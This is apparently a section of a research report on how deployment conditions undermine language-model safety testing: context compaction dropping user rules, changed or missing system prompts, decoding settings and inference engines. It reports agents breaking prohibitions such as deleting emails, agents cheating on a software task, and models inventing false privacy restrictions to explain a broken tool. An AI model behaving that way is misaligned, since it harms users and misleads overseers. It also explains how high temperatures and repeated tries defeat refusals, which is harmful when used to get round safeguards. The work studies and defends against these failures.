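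Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1. The violation rate was 60% when the summary left out the rule and 0% when the rule was put back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Three different agents broke the rules 7–13% of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1 and 33–93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5.1 itself broke them 53% of the time with DeepSeek-V4's summaries. A developer who tests only the agent could therefore miss the cause of the violations.

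### How often summaries lose rules

The studies disagree widely about how often this happens. The third, from October, is Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, who used more capable models on longer and more realistic tasks. In one task the agent had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating. They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had worked with an agent. The table compares the share of rules that remained in the summary:

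| Study | Setting | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Short agent tasks, summaries of up to 300 words | 88% |
| Chen | The same, summaries of up to 15 words | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules inserted into long sessions, mostly 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 rules from real software projects | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating, first summary | about 69% |
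| Salle and colleagues | The same, tenth summary | about 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real coding sessions | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a rule. Most of the 269 instructions in the real sessions weren't prohibitions, and the largest group described features the user wanted. The summaries lost only 6.2% of these feature requests, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also recover a requested feature from the files it has already written, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

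The models and histories also differ. Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open models and built many of their long histories by joining separate conversations. One set combined an average of 128 conversations per history, which makes a single early instruction easy to lose. When they shortened the histories in another set to 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90% of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model they tested, kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting.

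More capable models still have this problem. In the software task, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the summary instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the last one and nothing restores a lost rule.

No single percentage is therefore a good estimate of how often compaction loses rules. For real sessions with recent coding agents, the most realistic estimate is probably that one compaction loses roughly a third of prohibitions, though the sample was small and a judge model did the counting. A second judge found an overall loss of 24.5%, compared with the first judge's 19%.

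The studies also differ on whether models follow a rule that is present after compaction. In Chen's tests, the models never broke a rule that had survived. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One summary had restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a summary can cause harm by changing the goal as well as by omitting the rule.

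Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. Some agents in the software task cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues also found that compacting earlier or later made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A developer who looked only at those scores wouldn't know that the rules had disappeared.

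### Whether a lost instruction breaks an assumption of training

In all three studies, compaction removed instructions given in the conversation rather than a trained refusal. One could object that this has nothing to do with safety fine-tuning, since the weights are unchanged and a model can hardly obey a rule missing from its input. On this view, the software that made the summary is at fault.

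Chen's results give the objection some support. After compaction, violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Safety training had put some of the caution about these actions into the weights, which compaction doesn't change.

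Fine-tuning teaches a model to follow the limits that users and companies set, but it can only follow limits that are in the conversation history. A developer who tests with full histories finds that the model obeys its instructions. In deployment, software can edit those limits out of the history, and the same model can then break them. This reliance on an unedited history fits the definition of a deployment assumption, provided that R counts prohibited actions as well as harmful replies.

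The objection is right about where to look for a fix, because more refusal training won't restore a missing instruction. Training with compaction might help. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes coding tools, already includes summaries in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model. But if that training rewards only finished tasks, it does little to teach the model to keep a prohibition that slows the task.

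Compaction might affect trained refusals too. Suppose a user says early on that they want to hurt a relative, and much later asks an ordinary question about medicines. A model with the full history has grounds to refuse, but a summary that dropped the early message would leave only a harmless-looking question. Compaction could also make a model safer. In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, models became less safe as a simulated user kept pushing, and a summary might remove some of that pressure. None of the three studies tested either possibility, so a developer would have to compare replies to the same final request with the full history and with a summary.

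### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection, which Chen calls pinning, is to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history.

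Pinning requires someone to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds any rule it finds to a list. The list contained 90–95% of the rules. With it, agents choosing between two options picked the permitted one 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. The method took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. It could still miss a rule that a user only implies, or one that appears in a document instead of a message.

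Which messages the software keeps word for word also matters. In Chen's comparison of four compaction methods, violations were highest, at 38%, when the software kept only the most recent messages, and 0% when it also kept the oldest one, which contained the rule. Anthropic's compaction feature can keep the latest turns word for word and summarise the older ones. A rule from the start of a long session would then survive only if the summary included it.

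Many tools leave the system prompt out of compaction. When Chen put the rule there, compaction did not increase violations, but it increased them by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory. A company can protect its own rules by putting them in the system prompt, but someone who types "don't delete anything" into a chat usually can't edit that prompt.

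## The assumption of a hidden and unchanged system prompt

A rule in the system prompt usually survives compaction, but it only helps if the prompt itself is in place. Developers who rely on a system prompt for safety tend to make three assumptions at once:

1. Every conversation starts with a system prompt.
2. The prompt has the same text that the developer tested.
3. Users don't know what it says.

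The assumption that a system prompt is present fails when a programmer calls the API without one. The assumption that the prompt is unchanged fails when a deployer writes a different one, or when a company revises its own after testing. The assumption that the prompt is hidden fails when a user gets the model to reveal it, or when the company publishes it.

Testing one assumption provides little evidence about the others. For example, Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt doesn't show how the model behaves under the prompts that programmers write, some of which could be less safe than no prompt. A test without a system prompt would have missed the effect of the role-play text that Wei and colleagues put in GPT-4's system prompt.

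### Why secrecy is the weakest assumption

Removing or rewriting the system prompt s changes the input to the model, which computes p(· | s, history, request). A user's knowledge of s isn't part of that input, so it can affect the output only by changing the user's requests. For example, a user who knows the instructions can look for gaps in them. A tester with a fixed list of requests will therefore never detect a reliance on the prompt being secret. To find it, the tester has to show the prompt to the people who write the test requests.

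Cryptographers have long advised against this kind of reliance. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a captured cipher system is slow and expensive.

System prompts are hard to keep secret. A company may use the same prompt in millions of conversations, so a single leak reveals the prompt used in all of them. The model can also repeat or paraphrase the prompt, because it is part of the input every time. The company can write a new prompt after a leak, but the new prompt will differ from the one it tested, so restoring secrecy breaks the assumption that the prompt stays unchanged.

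The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because a system prompt has no equivalent of a key that stays secret when the rest of the cipher is known. Hiding the prompt may slow some attackers down, and a company can have commercial reasons to do it. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the prompt to be kept secret, but implies that refusals should hold up if someone publishes it.

Anthropic publishes some of Claude's system prompts, and xAI began publishing those of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, so the third assumption is already false for these prompts. Publication can even support the second assumption, since outsiders can compare versions and notice a change.

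### Measuring what a system prompt changes

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two effects.

Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Two measures follow:

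d′ = z(H) − z(F)

λ = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, λ (which most papers write as c), is lower when the model is more willing to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 2 and λ = 0. A model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones separates them equally well (d′ = 2) but is less willing to refuse (λ = 1).

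Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote 72 short system prompts with eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote prompts for each aim at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. The least detailed prompts stated a priority, the next level added conditions for applying it, and the most detailed also covered cases of doubt.

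Ten open-weight models received 850 requests under every prompt, 600 harmful and 250 harmless but alarmingly worded. To save money, the refusal analysis for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 28–30 requests. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

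| Factor | Variation in d′ | Variation in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Aim of the system prompt | 8.0% | 28.6% |
| Level of detail | 1.4% (could be chance) | 18.8% |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts about refusing, where λ averaged 0.30, than under prompts about answering, where it averaged 0.55. A model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the study, would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones at a λ of 0.30, compared with 74% and 4.0% at 0.55. More detailed prompts also lowered λ, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

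The percentages in the table make the contrast look a little sharper than it is. The average d′ was 2.46 for prompts about answering and 2.25 for prompts about relying on evidence, a gap of 0.21 that isn't much smaller than the 0.25 gap in λ. But a change in λ moves both z-scores by its full size, while a change in d′ moves each by only half. The direction of the d′ differences also varied between models, so a developer couldn't count on them.

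The finding held when Gupta and Tanwisuth left out the three closed models and when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. But only eight of those requests were harmful, so the d′ scores of individual closed models are rough.

Grading is a bigger concern. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the replies without seeing the requests, and its final labels matched a human rater's in 72 of 105 cases. Most disagreements involved replies that withheld something harmful but offered a safe alternative, and only 5 of those 27 labels matched. The analysis counts all such replies as non-refusals, so a prompt that replaced flat refusals with safe help would appear to make the model more permissive. A lower H in this study therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of harmful answers.

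The main comparisons also leave out the runs with no system prompt. They test the second assumption by changing the prompt's text, but they don't show what happens when the prompt is missing. Each prompt was only a sentence or two long and had one aim, whereas a company's real prompt may contain pages of instructions on many subjects.

### A worked example: PsychoSafe

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tested a missing prompt and a changed one on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. Their own system prompt instructs the model to refuse warmly in five areas, including self-harm, drugs and violence, and to suggest a step the person can take, point to professional help and end hopefully. The comparison prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

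The first two columns of numbers below come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording. In these columns, partial refusals count as refusals. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| One generic line | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
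| PsychoSafe | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Without a prompt, z(59.0%) = 0.228 and z(13.2%) = −1.117, so

d′ = 0.228 + 1.117 ≈ 1.34 and λ = −½ · (0.228 − 1.117) ≈ 0.44.

With the PsychoSafe prompt, z(78.5%) = 0.789 and z(24.0%) = −0.706, so

d′ = 0.789 + 0.706 ≈ 1.50 and λ = −½ · (0.789 − 0.706) ≈ −0.04.

Nearly all the improvement in refusing unsafe requests comes from the lower criterion. If d′ had stayed at 1.34 and only λ had changed, the model would have refused about 76% of unsafe requests and 26% of safe ones, close to the measured rates. The rise of 0.15 in d′ is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.19 for this many requests, so it could easily be chance. The fall of 0.49 in λ is about five times its standard error. The single generic line also produced the same d′ as the full PsychoSafe prompt.

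Whether a lower criterion for refusal is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. Among 1,000 requests like XSTest's, of which 10 were unsafe, the PsychoSafe prompt would add about two correct refusals and 107 mistaken ones. Mistaken refusals would be much rarer among ordinary messages, because XSTest's safe requests all look alarming. Even so, a developer who reported only the rise in correct refusals from 59.0% to 78.5% would leave out the added mistaken ones.

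The prompt had other benefits that these two measures don't capture. On 500 requests from its five areas, 95.2% of replies referred people to outside help, compared with 64.8% with the generic line. For someone in a crisis, that may matter more than a small change in the refusal rate.

The text had a different effect on a second test set, SORRY-Bench. On 403 plainly worded harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 17.1% of the time with no prompt, 13.2% with the generic line and 13.6% with the PsychoSafe prompt. Either drop could be due to chance. Across 19 altered versions of the requests, including translations and attempts at persuasion, the rates were 25.4%, 25.4% and 19.0%, so the reduction came from the specific text rather than from the presence of a prompt.

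### Moving the instructions into the weights

A developer could try to avoid the first two assumptions by training the model to behave this way without a prompt. Barmina and colleagues trained a model on about 7,000 examples of supportive refusals. On their own test requests, it refused 100% of the time with the generic line and 99.8% with the PsychoSafe prompt, so the prompt hardly mattered. On SORRY-Bench, it gave almost no harmful answers under any prompt.

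On XSTest, however, it refused only 17.0% of unsafe requests without a prompt, down from 59.0% before the training, and 3.6% of safe requests, down from 13.2%. By the formulas above, λ rose from 0.44 to 1.38 and d′ fell from 1.34 to 0.85, so the model had become less prone to refuse and worse at separating safe from unsafe requests. Barmina and colleagues think it treated the XSTest requests as outside the areas it had been trained on.

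Different grading may explain part of the conflict between the two test sets. SORRY-Bench checks whether a reply fulfils the harmful request, while XSTest checks whether the model refuses. A supportive message that neither refuses nor helps would pass the first check and fail the second. But the training examples were narrow, built from only 14 handwritten replies. A developer who tested the trained model only on similar requests would have concluded that the model no longer needed a system prompt.

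### Safety wording and false explanations

Deployers' prompts are part of the configuration, so adding a standard safety sentence to one also needs testing. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta harmless office tasks, such as looking up a customer's profile. The lookup tool reported success but returned empty or broken data. A good reply would tell the user that the lookup had failed.

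Under a neutral system prompt, the models invented a restriction in one of 396 replies, and that reply cited the limits of the available functions, not a privacy or security policy. Singh then added two sentences to the prompt about protecting privacy and not sharing restricted information. With this prompt, the models invented restrictions, such as privacy or security rules, in 15 of 380 replies (3.95%), nine of which involved medical records. Neither the prompt nor the tool's description restricted access to the records, and the tool had returned no usable data.

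The added sentences included an instruction to be careful with confidential data, so some caution about medical records was reasonable. The explanations were still false, and they could keep a company from noticing a broken tool. Neither d′ nor λ would reveal the problem, because both measure only refusals, not the reasons a model gives. The models also presented the empty data as a real result much more often, in 57% of replies under the neutral prompt.

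### The dispute over election answers

A disagreement before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which configuration a test's results apply to. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good on seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in three of Claude's answers.

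McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the findings for NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises that story, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web responses comparable.

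Anthropic's objection is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the system prompts on claude.ai include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation. API users don't get those instructions automatically. But the app also shows a banner that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan website, and it can search the web for recent information. When search was available in Anthropic's tests, two Claude models used it for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

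A wrong registration deadline seems more likely to come from a missing web search than from a missing sentence about neutrality. So if the app did give better answers, the system prompt might have had little to do with it. If the answers were equally accurate in both places, we still couldn't infer anything about refusals, because the study measured factual errors.

The testers' reply also leaves questions open. Two sets of answers can have the same error rate but contain different errors, so "comparable" results could include many answers that improved and many that got worse. The app may also have changed during the study. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) describes stronger election safeguards, and the spokesperson told NPR that the company had recently updated claude.ai's default instructions for requests for voting advice. A comparison made before that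 update might not hold after it.

The case shows that a company and an outside tester can disagree about whether a result applies to the product people use, but it doesn't show how much Claude's system prompt affected the answers. Measuring that would require asking the same questions with and without the claude.ai prompt, while keeping web search and everything else fixed. Anthropic could prevent such disagreements by reporting results separately for each product.

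### Changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest public examples of a changed system prompt come from Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that on 14 May someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process, and had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock.

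In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around the bot, not the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had supplied instructions that xAI had not meant to use. By removing and testing parts of them, xAI found the lines responsible, which were instructions to be willing to offend, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to keep replies engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have responded responsibly or declined.

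Both incidents show that new instructions can change a deployed model's behaviour within hours while its weights stay the same. The May case is weak evidence about safety training, because Grok followed an instruction from the part of the input where its developer's instructions normally appear, which is what developers train models to do. The July case is closer to a broken safety assumption because, according to xAI, the instructions made Grok less likely to decline.

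Neither incident provides a value for R(c). People shared the worst replies, and nobody published how often Grok produced them or what it would have written under the old prompt. The July instructions also made Grok give more weight to other users' posts, so the failure depended on the conversation history as well as the system prompt. xAI is the only source for the cause, since outsiders could not rerun the bot with the faulty instructions.

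xAI had already been publishing Grok's prompts for almost two months when the July incident happened. Publication lets outsiders check the text that a company intends to use, but the outdated code sent Grok something else. To enforce the second assumption, a developer would have to log the complete input that reaches the model and compare its system prompt with the tested one.

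## The assumption of standard decoding and serving software

A model's reply depends on both the input and how software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. In a release test, the developer typically uses one set of decoding settings, asks each question once or a few times, and runs the weights with one program. Anyone who downloads the weights can change all of this. A user of a closed model may not be able to change the settings, but can still ask the same question many times.

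### How a likely refusal can lose

Suppose that after a harmful request, a model has three candidates for the first token of its reply. "I" leads to a refusal, "The" leads to some safe general information, and "Sure" leads to a harmful answer. Their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. The table shows the chance (%) that the software picks each one under different settings:

| Decoding | "I" | "The" | "Sure" |
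|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Temperature 2 | 69.1 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 91.8 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 69.1 | 20.6 | 10.3 |

At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141, and divides each by their sum, 1.373. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the ratios between their probabilities shrink, and "Sure" becomes about five times as likely.

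Top-p can hide this risk in a test. At a temperature of 1, "I" and "The" have a combined probability of 98%, so a top-p of 0.95 drops "Sure" and a tester never sees a harmful opening. If the software applies temperature before top-p, as most programs do, a temperature of 2 lowers the combined probability to 89.7%, so "Sure" stays in. Raising only the temperature would then increase harmful openings from none to about one in ten.

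A sampled refusal also depends on several tokens in a row. If each of its first four tokens has a 97% chance of being drawn, all four are drawn only 89% of the time. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to requests that the open model Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, 43% of the replies differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest still refused in different words.

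Sampling can also produce a refusal when greedy decoding would not. Suppose the first token of a reply has a probability of 30% of being "I", 25% of being "Sorry" and 45% of being "Sure", and the first two lead to refusals. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure", but sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a refusal 55% of the time. A higher temperature can therefore make harmful answers more likely for some requests and less likely for others, so its effect on R(c) depends on the mix of requests.

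### Evidence on temperature

Concern about decoding settings goes back to 2023, when Huang and colleagues published *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. According to Howard and colleagues, that paper found that changing settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained models. Later studies disagree about how much temperature matters.

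*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *ChatBug*, found that two small reasoning models became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. For a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of requests on which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. This share can fall even if the average reply is no less safe, because the five replies differ more from one another at a high temperature, giving the model more chances to fail at least once.

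*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured the average reply by sampling each request 100 times at each temperature. The failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. But "failure" here covers more than harmful answers. A companion paper on the same method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), also counts gibberish as a failure, so broken text may account for some of the increase. Broadwater also takes the failures at temperature 0 as a sign of randomness, which doesn't follow, because a model can fail on the same request every time.

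*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examines how temperature affects both the average rate of compliance with harmful requests and the consistency of replies to the same request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The five labels were not all the same for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. However, the full compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that replies at that setting may have been less coherent rather than safer.

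People might also disagree about most of the unstable requests. In Larsen's detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. An overall instability rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline requests the test contains.

A sweep over a wider range comes from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested a 7B version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with top-p fixed at 0.9. The requests came from SORRY-Bench and from AILuminate, another set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that each judge counted as unsafe:

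| Temperature | AILuminate, main judge | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 | SORRY-Bench, main judge | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| 1.3 | 14.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.6 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The main judge's rates barely changed up to a temperature of 1.0. At 1.3 they more than doubled, but the rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks whether a reply fulfils the request, fell by almost two-thirds. At 1.6 the SORRY-Bench judge found no harmful answers, which Latif and colleagues attribute to the model writing broken text. A half-broken reply may contain enough harmful material for one judge to flag it but too little for another to count it as an answer. Above 1.0, whether the model seems to get more or less dangerous therefore depends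 on the choice of judge.

In small open models without long reasoning, ordinary temperatures seem to have little effect on the average rate of harmful answers, but they make individual replies less predictable. *SafeChain*'s results may differ because a reasoning model samples far more tokens before it answers, which gives sampling more chances to change the outcome. Temperature may also matter more when the weights are compressed.

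### Small rates over many tries

Less predictable replies matter to anyone who asks more than once. If each try has probability p of producing a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 99.3% for 500. An attacker needs only one success, so a model whose failure rate looks negligible in a release test can offer little protection against someone with patience or a short script.

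The formula applies to a single request, whereas R(c) is an average over many. Suppose R(c) is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, then 100 tries at any one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. But the average would also be 1% if the model always gave a harmful answer to one request in 100 and never to the other 99. Repeating a request would then gain nothing, while trying all 100 requests once would be certain to produce a harmful answer.

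Real models fall between these extremes. The *SafeChain* researchers sent 60 harmful requests to a range of reasoning models five times each. The last column below shows how often all five replies would be safe if every request carried the same risk:

| Model | Safe replies | Requests with all five safe | Expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 35.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
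| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 60.0% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| QwQ | 97.0% | 93.3% | 85.9% |

In every row, more requests stayed safe than would be expected if all requests were equally likely to get a harmful reply, so the harmful replies were concentrated in certain requests. Repetition still made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply only 6.3% of the time, but more than a fifth of the requests got at least one harmful reply when tried five times.

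*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this concentration to estimate risks too rare for a normal test to catch. If request i has probability pᵢ of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one across n different requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the largest few values of pᵢ contribute most of it. The method estimates pᵢ for each test request, converts it to a score, −log(−log pᵢ), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line forecasts the highest pᵢ in a much larger set of requests.

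With 900 test requests and 90,000 in use, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. But Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which is quicker than sampling whole replies but only a proxy for it. They also assumed that requests in testing and in use come from the same source. Because pᵢ depends on the decoding settings, a forecast for one temperature doesn't apply to another.

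Treating repeated tries as independent is also an approximation. Broadwater notes that replies from a hosted service may be correlated through shared conditions on the server, which would make the margins of error too narrow. Under greedy decoding, the tries are nearly identical, so repeating a request gains little. But the strongest closed models mostly don't let programmers change the temperature, which rules out extreme settings while still allowing users to repeat a request. A developer who tests such a model with one reply per request therefore learns little about the replies a user could get by asking 100 times.

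### Refusal-gated decoding

Some people want high temperatures for good reasons, such as variety in fiction. Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep the variety without losing refusals. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The software processes the request once and stores the result.
2. It starts a reply with greedy decoding and compares the text, token by token, with a list of the model's usual refusal openings.
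3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software throws it away and samples a new reply from the stored request at the user's temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching, the software finishes the greedy reply and returns it.

Checking a few words is usually enough to detect a refusal because the wording is so uniform. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests in one test set, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I".

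The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 requests. At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3%. The difference was larger when each request was tried ten times. With ordinary sampling, 14.5–38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal, compared with 1.5–11.9% with the gate.

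For requests that the model doesn't refuse, the gate added 2.2–4.3% to the typical response time. Writing a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the response time. A second version cut the delay to at most 0.5% by reading the model's activations at the last token before the reply and skipping the greedy start when the result was clear. These activations predicted refusal almost perfectly in all seven models, with scores above 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. This fits the earlier evidence that models prepare a refusal before they write anything.

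The gains somewhat overstate the safety benefit because about half of the requests were harmless, and the method also preserves any mistaken refusals of those. The gate adds nothing when the greedy reply is harmful, and it can miss refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, it missed about a fifth of them, although most of the sampled replies that followed were refusals anyway. The method suits a company that hosts an open model and lets customers choose the temperature, but someone running downloaded weights can leave it out.

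Decoding can defeat a refusal through randomness. It can also do so by forcing the output into a prescribed structure, because the software may exclude the tokens the model would have used to refuse.

### The same weights in different engines

An inference engine, the program that runs a model, carries out billions of multiplications and additions for each token. Different engines arrange this work differently to save time and memory. In principle they all compute the same probabilities from the same weights, and few people consider that the engine could affect safety.

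In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They kept the weights, hardware and chat template the same and used greedy decoding. They measured the safety of two models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B was consistently robust, with an attack success rate of 2.0% under vLLM. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 51.8% under vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines.

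The 8.9-point gap is worth knowing about but easy to overrate. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, so the gap amounts to about nine of them. It is also the difference between the highest and lowest of six results, which tends to grow as more engines are tested. The affected model complied about half the time and was unsafe on every engine, while Llama stayed safe on all of them.

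To find out why engines differ, Pape and colleagues used maths and science tests instead of refusals. The largest gap between engines was 16.6 points, again for the DeepSeek model. Much of it came from hidden defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the input, even though the researchers had already applied the template and asked it to leave the text unaltered. Removing this token raised the DeepSeek model's maths score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words by default, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points.

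Neither default necessarily has the same effect on refusals. But an extra token at the start of the input is a small template error, like the trailing space that Lin and colleagues found by accident, and a repetition penalty is a decoding setting that the tester never chose. An engine could change the template and decoding settings even if a developer specified both correctly.

The remaining differences came from rounding. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This usually doesn't matter, but if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token. This should affect refusals most when a model is almost evenly split between refusing and answering. That would explain why a model that refuses nearly everything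 hardly changes between engines, though the study didn't test this explanation.

A model can give different replies even when the settings are the same. Latif and colleagues ran one OLMo 3 model twice with identical greedy settings, and only 63% of the replies on SORRY-Bench and 55% on AILuminate matched exactly. The two runs had unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0% on SORRY-Bench, and 5.4% and 4.8% on AILuminate. A difference of less than a percentage point between two configurations of this model could therefore be due to variation between runs alone.

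Two engines can also have similar scores even when the model's replies differ. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama's final answers to maths questions differed from the reference implementation's on 27% of questions, far more than the difference in accuracy. Similarly, R(c) could be equal under two engines even if the model refused different requests under each.

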